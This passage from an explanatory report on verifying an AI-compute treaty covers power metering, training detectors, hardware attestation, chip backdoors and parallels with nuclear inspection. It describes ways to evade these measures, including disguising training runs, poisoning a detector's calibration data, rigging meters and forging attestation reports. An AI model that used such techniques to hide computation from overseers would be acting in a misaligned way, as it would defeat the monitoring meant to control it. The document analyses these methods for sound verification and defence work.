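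Scher and Thiergart's remedies include making leftover hours harder to combine. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but a very slow connection to the outside, which could carry a language model's answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. A group working alone would need about 226 days to reach the treaty's limit. They think engineers could probably build such groups with minor changes to existing technology. Like Cankaya's small pods, the groups would suit halls that only run finished models.

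V is also easy to overstate. A provider could use one real job to explain two sets of chip-hours, and both records would pass a random challenge. Inspectors can look for records with the same inputs and outputs, but some duplication is innocent, since a run that restarts from a saved version repeats the work done since that version was saved. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to account for duplicated operations, which use chip-hours without advancing the run.

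### The number of chips

An error in the accelerator count, N, is worse than an error in any single record, because the provider doesn't have to account for the hours of an accelerator left off the list. The slower hidden run needs 320 accelerators, or 40 nodes of eight, and inspectors whose count is 2% too low could miss all of them.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a low-tech method, in which inspectors visit the site, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Without cameras, a provider could move chips between buildings ahead of the inspectors. The count has to include machines that seem useless. If 4% of the example site's accelerators are awaiting repair, that is 800 chips, more than twice as many as the slower run needs. Inspectors could ask the provider to disconnect those machines and store them under camera, so that no one can put them back into use unnoticed.

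Inspectors should also test a random sample of the chips that look ordinary. The replicas in the Super Micro case had the right labels but didn't work, and a provider could move the real accelerators elsewhere and fill the racks with such replicas. If 320 of the 20,000 chips are replicas, switching on 286 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. The same calculation applies to sampling records, but a chip that doesn't work is much easier to recognise than a false job.

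### What a power meter can and can't reveal

Inspectors can check whether chips are idle by measuring electricity use, which doesn't depend on anyone's records. Avellar and Grunewald mention electricity use as an alternative to billed hours for estimating a customer's computation. If each working accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the whole example site draws 28 megawatts, and the hidden run on 2,000 accelerators accounts for 2.8 megawatts of that.

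If the provider records those accelerators as idle, the meter reading will be higher than the records imply. Idle machines still use some electricity, say 0.3 kilowatts each, so the expected reading is 25.8 megawatts and the actual reading is 2.2 megawatts higher. A meter accurate to 1% would be off by at most 0.28 megawatts, so the discrepancy would be obvious if the inspectors know how much power the cooling uses. For the slower run, the excess is only about 0.35 megawatts, which a hot week or an inefficient pump could explain.

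If the provider instead labels the run a weather model, the meter reads 28 megawatts, which is what inspectors would expect from the records. A total power reading can show that equipment recorded as idle was running, but not that a run was mislabeled.

Metering also has to cover all the electricity the building uses. A host government could run a second cable into the building or install generators, so inspectors would need meters on every known supply and a way to search for hidden ones.

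Even a perfect meter leaves more room for hidden work than the simple calculation suggests, because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on A100s. Changing the number format altered it by a factor of 13.5, and changing the values being multiplied nearly doubled it, with zeros using the least. For 16-bit work alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A provider can declare a job that could plausibly use 2.19 picojoules per operation, run it at 1.10, and use the remaining energy for undeclared work.

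If D is the number of declared operations, the energy budget allows up to

H = [(e_high − e_low) × D + S] ÷ e_hidden

hidden operations. Here e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, e_hidden is the cost of a hidden one, and S is the uncertainty about the energy the machine uses apart from computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. A nearly idle chip offers little cover, while a fully occupied one has no spare time, so the worst case is in between.

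In the worst case, an A100 could hide 1.16 times as much work as it could do in the whole period at its declared 16-bit precision. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use faster 8-bit arithmetic. It assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, which may be impossible. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job on numbers that take more energy to process and a dishonest job on numbers that take less, adding enough hidden work to match the honest job's energy use. The dishonest job hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

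Re-execution helps because it measures how much energy the declared job uses. But the worst case stays at about one whole machine unless inspectors can also observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for doing that is ready for use. With such a method, the worst case would fall to 0.34 of a machine. It would fall to 0.059 if the hidden work also used at least as much energy as the language-model computations the researchers measured, and the chip stayed warm throughout.

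Even 0.059 would be too much for the treaty in the example. If it applied to all 20,000 accelerators, it would leave room for about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, nine times the limit. This extrapolation is rough because the measurements came from individual A100s, through a counter on the chip instead of an external meter, and Kimpson and colleagues don't give a figure for a whole site.

### Telling training from other work

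A meter that takes many readings a second records the pattern of a job's power use as well as the total. Training alternates between heavy computation and quieter periods when chips exchange or apply updates. It also needs about three times as much computation per token as inference, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it. In 2026, several research groups tried to recognise training from these power readings, including when someone was disguising it.

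Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran 1,404 tests on nine types of GPU and held a five-round contest in which an evader invented disguises and a defender retrained the detector. In the last round, the evader knew how the detector worked. The results depend on the readings being genuine, since a provider that can forge them doesn't need to disguise its training.

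In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective was to mix inference with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when the model updates caught nearly all of these cases. This disguise is less useful for a forbidden run than it sounds, because low-rank adaptation normally adjusts an already trained model.

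Both detectors had to learn from examples of training, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work, here inference and idling, and treated anything unlike it as suspicious. This is close to what inspectors need, since they must check whether a chip did what its entry describes. Kimpson tested five disguises with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200.

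Inspectors are more likely to get a power meter for a whole building than a probe for every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using such a meter to detect the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they adapted a technique that sonar operators use to track a tone as its pitch changes. Of eight ways to disguise training, the most effective was to vary the work in each step by extreme amounts. In small training experiments, this took 93–267% more computation to produce an equally good model.

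| Experiment | What it measured | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of training periods detected | At least 99.9% detected |
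| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of training runs detected | As few as 27% of five-minute periods detected, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests and disguises differed. Kimpson didn't include diluted low-rank adaptation, the hardest case for the others, and used a model with only 168 million weights. Long runs favour the inspectors in all of these experiments, because a disguise that works for five minutes has to keep working for 90 days.

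Detection was also easier at the simulated site than it would be at the example site. One job drew 90% of the power used for AI at the simulated site, whereas the hidden run at the example site draws 10% and could be hard to pick out among other customers' jobs. Metering each row of racks separately would help, because the run would make up a larger share of what each meter measured. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips at once was easier to recognise than training on one, and their detector caught at least 99.6% of the disguised cases.

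Alarms are a bigger obstacle for probes on individual chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 20,000 probes would raise about 2,300 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that set off alarms together for days. They would still have to find out what those chips were doing, because an alarm only means that the work didn't match its declaration.

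Kimpson also showed how a provider could spoil the method. The inspectors have to record permitted work on the provider's chips to set the level that triggers an alarm. When he added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one of the disguises. It still detected undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so nothing seemed wrong. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

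None of these detectors can distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one of the same kind. If the provider labels the forbidden run as a dozen small training jobs for an affiliated company, the power traces will show training, which matches the records. The inspectors must then return to challenging records and rerunning the recorded jobs. Baker and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, using re-execution to check what the declared jobs were and sensors to estimate whether those jobs account for the total.

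### Chips at undeclared sites

Everything so far concerns a site the inspectors know about. At an undeclared one, a government could run 320 accelerators on about 450 kilowatts.

Scher and Thiergart would look for missing chips instead of secret buildings. Few companies make advanced accelerators, so inspectors could compare the number shipped to a country with the number listed at its sites. If manufacturers shipped 100,000 and the inspectors can find only 97,000, the other 3,000 could reach the treaty's limit in about ten days. Some of them will have broken or been moved abroad, and the inspectors would need proof of that.

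Such a count can't easily cover chips sold before it began. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might not be able to locate them all. He concluded that these chips set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors could reliably detect. Usage records, however good, couldn't verify a treaty that forbids training runs small enough to be done on the untracked chips.

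### Plutonium of the wrong age

Nuclear inspectors have disproved a state's records with physical evidence from the sites it declared. In its first account of its nuclear material, in May 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped dust from equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so about 5% of it decays in the first year and 14% in three. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, rather than just one. The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the plutonium North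 Korea had presented, although both were supposed to come from the same operation.

The agency concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared, but couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, which American satellite images had helped to identify. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

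Once a job ends and the memory is cleared, an accelerator retains no dated physical trace of what it computed. In North Korea, inspectors could check the paperwork against the age of the plutonium, but inspectors who arrive two years after a computing job cannot check its records against the hardware in the same way. They can rely only on evidence collected at the time, such as Shavit's snapshots or a power trace.

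A finished model may be the closest equivalent to the mismatched plutonium. If the inspectors challenge a record of a model answering customers' questions, the provider has to supply the model so that they can repeat the work. They can then ask when and where the provider trained it, and which usage records cover the training. A large model with no recorded training would suggest that some chip-hours went unrecorded, perhaps at a site the inspectors have never visited. The provider can avoid the question by using the model only at the undeclared site where it was trained.

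## Whose hardware, keys and premises can both sides rely on?

An accelerator keeps no dated trace of its past work, so inspectors depend on readings that an instrument took at the time. If someone working for the inspected side designed or built that instrument, holds the keys that sign its readings, or owns the building it stands in, the readings may be worthless.

### Four instruments and their roots of trust

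| Instrument | Designer | Maker | Holder of the keys | Who controls the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed counter in an accelerator | Chip vendor, such as NVIDIA | Contract factory, often TSMC in Taiwan | The chip has its own key; the vendor has the keys that approve chips and firmware | Provider |
| Log server | Provider | Commercial server maker | Provider; each witness has its own key | Provider |
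| Network tap | Both sides, for the Secure Gateway Device | Each side makes the processor it relies on | Each side | Provider, with the inspectors' guards inside |
| Power meter | Meter company or inspectors | Meter company or inspectors | Owner of the meter | Provider or electricity company |

A provider acting alone can physically access any hardware on its own premises and sign any record with its log keys. A colluding customer usually adds little, because customers neither build nor guard the measuring instruments. The exception is a company like Google, which designs accelerators, rents them out and trains its own models on them. Inspectors there would be reading counters designed by the company under inspection and running firmware it had signed.

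If the host government helps falsify the records, the signed counter's reliability depends on where the chip vendor is based. At an American site with NVIDIA chips, the US government could press NVIDIA to sign firmware that undercounts. At a Chinese site with the same chips, Beijing has less influence over the vendor, but its laboratories could study the chips undisturbed for years. If the chips came from Huawei, Beijing could both press the vendor and study the chips. Today's counters are a weak starting point in any case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chip designers meant them for debugging and that firmware can access them.

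The inspectors would still depend on witnesses abroad for the log server. The tap's weak point is still the building around it, though the government could also interfere with spare parts at customs and with the guards' visas.

The power meter may be the easiest device to tamper with. The state often owns the grid company, and a signature authenticates only the number that the meter produced. If the provider falsely records 2,000 accelerators as idle, the inspectors expect the example site to draw 25.8 megawatts, but it actually draws 28. A current sensor that reads 8% low would hide the difference, and the meter's readings would still have valid signatures.

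### What a government can make a company do

In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone ran only system software that Apple had signed, so the order in effect required Apple to sign the new software. Apple refused. The government dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether it could compel a company to sign. A chip vendor ordered to sign false metering firmware would face a similar demand, but a secrecy order might stop it from telling anyone.

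China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets. In 2024, the US Congress widened the range of companies that must assist foreign-intelligence surveillance to include many that only have access to equipment for carrying or storing communications. Both laws concern intelligence collection. Neither expressly lets the state order a company to falsify records for treaty inspectors, but a government that had already decided to break a treaty would be unlikely to let that stop it.

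A vendor under orders may be able to forge a report without tampering with the chip. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that vendors of processors with confidential computing know each attestation key, or the secret from which the chip derives it, and certify the key on that basis. A vendor that kept those secrets could sign a report that appears to come from a machine that never produced it.

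Hardware bought from a neutral country may still be rigged. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades the company sold rigged machines to foreign governments. Cankaya doubts that commercial vendors could resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone their own, so he wants a system with no single chain of trust. One rule he mentions is to check that both sides have signed a program before a machine runs it. An accelerator that followed this rule would reject firmware signed only by a vendor under government coercion, but secure boot on NVIDIA's current chips checks only NVIDIA's signature.

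### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, an accelerator designed for China to stay within US export limits. Washington had agreed to let sales resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors, and its chief security officer published a statement opposing kill switches.

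The regulator's announcement gave no technical evidence, and Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips. But NVIDIA couldn't prove its denial. The functions that worried the regulator resemble those that supporters of location checks and expiring licences want in chips, so a treaty that required such functions would confirm the suspicion.

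The US government similarly distrusts Chinese hardware. In November 2022, the US communications regulator stopped approving new equipment from Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds. A treaty that relied on vendors' signatures would require each government to accept evidence from companies whose products it has publicly treated as a possible threat.

### The security record of attestation hardware

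Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips, one of which is a mixed track record. iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s, but in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

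Another obstacle is poor security practice. Experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA had no programme that paid people for reporting flaws, and companies with such programmes seldom offered more than $100,000. A flaw that could hide the run on 2,000 accelerators might be worth much more to a cheat, since the chip-hours alone would sell for $8.64 million.

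The other four obstacles are harder to remove. Vendors have reasons to favour speed and an early release over security. Inspectors may distrust the designers and factories, and the inspected side controls the buildings that house the chips. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so replacing the chips may be the only fix.

Research in 2025 and 2026 found serious weaknesses in current products. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA in an attack called TEE.fail. They needed physical access, control of the operating system and equipment costing under $1,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack took about three minutes. NVIDIA's chips were affected because their confidential computing works only with an Intel or AMD processor, as Gu and colleagues explain. SecurityWeek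 reported that an attacker could run AI workloads without any protection as a result. The tested Intel machines had the status "up to date", so insisting on the latest updates would not have protected inspectors.

Other attacks didn't require anyone to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes a software-only attack that obtained the root secret behind attestation on AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, its current form of confidential computing. A report from one of these chips therefore no longer proves that its firmware is updated. Tom's Hardware covered a flaw that let a malicious cloud provider read protected memory and forge AMD attestation reports by using its normal control of the motherboard's firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* reports that a routing flaw affects only some products based on the company's Zen 5 design, and lists fixes that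 AMD has released or plans to release.

A weakness in TDX, Intel's equivalent technology, matters less for usage records. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from protected machines, and advises programmers on how to prevent this. Such a leak would harm customers but wouldn't by itself let a provider forge a usage count.

The vendors generally try to fix software flaws but promise less protection against attackers with physical access. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position that this type of attack is out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces extra defences against a different flaw that requires physical access, although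 that flaw was also outside the threat model. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's threat model as covering tampering with the connection between processor and GPU but excluding sophisticated attacks that open the chip's package.

These exclusions make sense for a bank that rents machines from a provider it trusts to secure the premises, but treaty inspectors need protection from the people who control access to those premises.

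Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for hardware that resists attacks like TEE.fail. He proposes that the organisation running a machine certify the processor's unique identity number, so that a customer can confirm that a report came from a processor in, say, a well-guarded bank. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes. But Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines, which doesn't hold under a treaty, where the possible attacker is the provider that runs them. Inspectors could adapt the idea by issuing certificates themselves, only for processors in halls they guard, and revoking a certificate when its machine leaves, though the certificates' reliability would then depend on the guards.

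### Why nobody can readily prove that a chip is clean

A chip with no known flaws could still contain a deliberate one. Thousands of engineers in several countries may have access to a design before it reaches the factory. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hidden malicious circuits mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture, long before a treaty inspector would see the chip.

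Ordinary testing can't rule out such a change. Suppose a counter works correctly until it receives one particular 128-bit number, after which it undercounts. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and a tester checking a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale (2026)* notes that the quick tests suited to large deliveries offer little protection against changes that leave normal behaviour intact, while the most conclusive methods usually destroy the chip.

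A laboratory that opens a chip to inspect it needs the design for comparison. The vendor would have to disclose that design, which is among its most valuable secrets, and the laboratory would have to match billions of transistors against it. Baker and colleagues list this matching as an open research problem. Even a match would show only that the factory had followed the design, which might itself contain a back door. Cankaya also cites a demonstration of tampering that was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope, because it added no circuits and left the layout unchanged.

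A factory can tamper with a chip even when the design it receives is trustworthy. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries (2019)* tested defences on more than 60 chip layouts, using three open-source designs and four kinds of malicious change. Every defence left the chips vulnerable to some extent, and some didn't help at all.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field from design to manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues take examples of threats from this survey, including malicious design blocks bought from other companies and a different piece of silicon swapped into the package, none of which could be patched after delivery.

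Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. For usage records, that would mean concentrating on the few chips that count, hash or sign. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets. The parties would still have to verify that the authority was neutral, as Crypto AG's customers failed to do with their supplier.

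### What nuclear inspectors learned about instruments

Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. To confirm that an object is a warhead, inspectors need to measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would display only whether an object passed. The host had to be sure that such an instrument couldn't leak its secrets, and the inspectors had to be able to trust the result it displayed.

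A common proposal for warhead inspections is that the host supplies several identical units of the inspection equipment. The inspectors randomly choose which to use and which to take home and dismantle, because the host won't release a unit that has been near a warhead. The same rule could apply to taps that have handled a provider's data. If the provider supplies eight pairs of taps and rigs one in each pair, the chance that the inspectors install all eight rigged taps is 1 in 256. If the provider needs only one rigged tap to be installed, it can rig one in a single pair and have a 50% chance of success. In that case, the inspectors would do better to ask for ten copies and install one.

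Physicists at Princeton tried a different solution, building a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered early Apple computers. Nobody at that time had a reason to plan a back door for a warhead inspection decades later, and the chip has only about 3,500 transistors. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion. Cankaya reads the nuclear record as a warning, because after three decades researchers had failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips.

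The IAEA's routine inspections of civilian sites are more encouraging, because the agency often shares equipment with plant operators or other inspectorates. The IAEA's glossary describes data authentication as assurance that information came from a known sensor and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced it. The model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s gives inspectors the right to check that the operator's instruments work and are correctly calibrated, make independent measurements and apply seals.

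The agency can put a shared sensor and its wiring under seal, and have the data signed as close to the sensor as possible so that nobody can substitute a signal further down the cable. It can also test the sensor against a known quantity. For example, inspectors can weigh a reference mass of their own on the operator's scale before they weigh a uranium cylinder.

Inspectors could test a data centre's power meter in much the same way. They might connect a one-megawatt bank of heaters, like those engineers use to test generators, and see whether the reading rises by a megawatt. The sensor that reads 8% low would show a rise of only 920 kilowatts. They would have to switch the heaters on and off several times to distinguish the added load from the site's normal fluctuations. They would also have to come back unannounced, because a provider could install the rigged sensor after the test.

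### The price of four remedies

The table gives rough costs for several ways governments could reduce the need for trust at the example site. The site's 20,000 accelerators would cost $600 million at $30,000 each. The guard costs are based on ten posts, with five people each to cover every shift, at $150,000 a person.

| Remedy | Cost at the example site | Lead time | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
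| Open designs | Up to $600 million if every accelerator needs replacing | About 5½ to 8 years for new accelerators; months to demonstrate a simple tap | The delivered chip may differ from the published design |
| Random removal for destructive testing | $8.6 million for 286 accelerators, plus laboratory work | Depends on the vendor disclosing its design | The laboratory may miss a subtle change |
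| Separate devices that must agree | $6 million to $60 million, if they cost 1–10% as much as the accelerators | Weeks or months, as a target | Devices may share a hidden flaw, and some readings can't be recalculated |
| Seals, cameras and guards | $7.5 million a year for guards | Probably months, to recruit people and agree on access | Bribery, expulsion and changes made before the guards arrived |

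Open designs take longest because chip companies plan years ahead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for them to become widespread. It also describes a "guarantee processor", a small chip that would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor its instructions and data. Engineers could base it on open-source security designs such as OpenTitan. A small processor is easier to protect than a whole accelerator, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator.

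The table assumes a sample of 286 accelerators, as in the test for replicas, which is enough only if the laboratory always recognises tampering. If it recognises tampering only half the time, it needs 573 chips, worth $17.2 million. A malicious change in the design would be in every chip, so a laboratory that could recognise it would need only one. But few vendors would want a rival country's laboratory to map their latest product transistor by transistor, and the US government might forbid it. Simple parts are much easier to remove. Cankaya wants the optical splitters to be swappable during operation, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at very short notice.

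Separate devices avoid most of this laboratory work because each side checks the other's output. Each side still needs at least one device it can trust, and Cankaya estimates that securing the supply chain of even a fibre-optic receiver takes years and expensive facilities. The devices also have to be different from one another, because if they all came from the same factory, one hidden flaw could make them agree on a false result. Cankaya cites an academic prototype, SAFER PATH, that was meant to use diverse processors but used 30 identical cores on a single chip.

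Guards and seals are the oldest remedy, and the other three partly depend on them, since checking a chip is no use if someone can swap it afterward. Seals alone are weak. In 1997, a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory reported that it had defeated all 94 types of security seal it examined with quick, cheap methods. Inspectors therefore combine seals with cameras and visits, so that an intruder has to get past several safeguards at once.

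Baker and colleagues suggest dividing custody of the computers that analyse sensitive data. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate the machines. The provider's side would control an outer room around them, block radio signals and other connections, and check that nobody left with a storage device. This would let the inspectors guard against tampering and the provider's side guard against leaks without relying entirely on each other's staff, though bribery would remain a risk for both.

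This arrangement suits a small room better than a hall of 20,000 accelerators in a building the host constructed. In 1985, the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after discovering that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. American workers with security clearances eventually rebuilt the top floors with imported materials, and the building opened in 2000. If inspectors found hidden wiring throughout a data centre, they would similarly have to either rebuild part of it or accept that they could not control some rooms.

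*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware, as the IAEA does. In December 2002, North Korea broke the agency's seals at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The equipment couldn't prevent this, but the agency knew within days. A government that wanted to cheat secretly would have to leave the seals intact and the cameras running, and tamper with something the inspectors had already accepted as clean.
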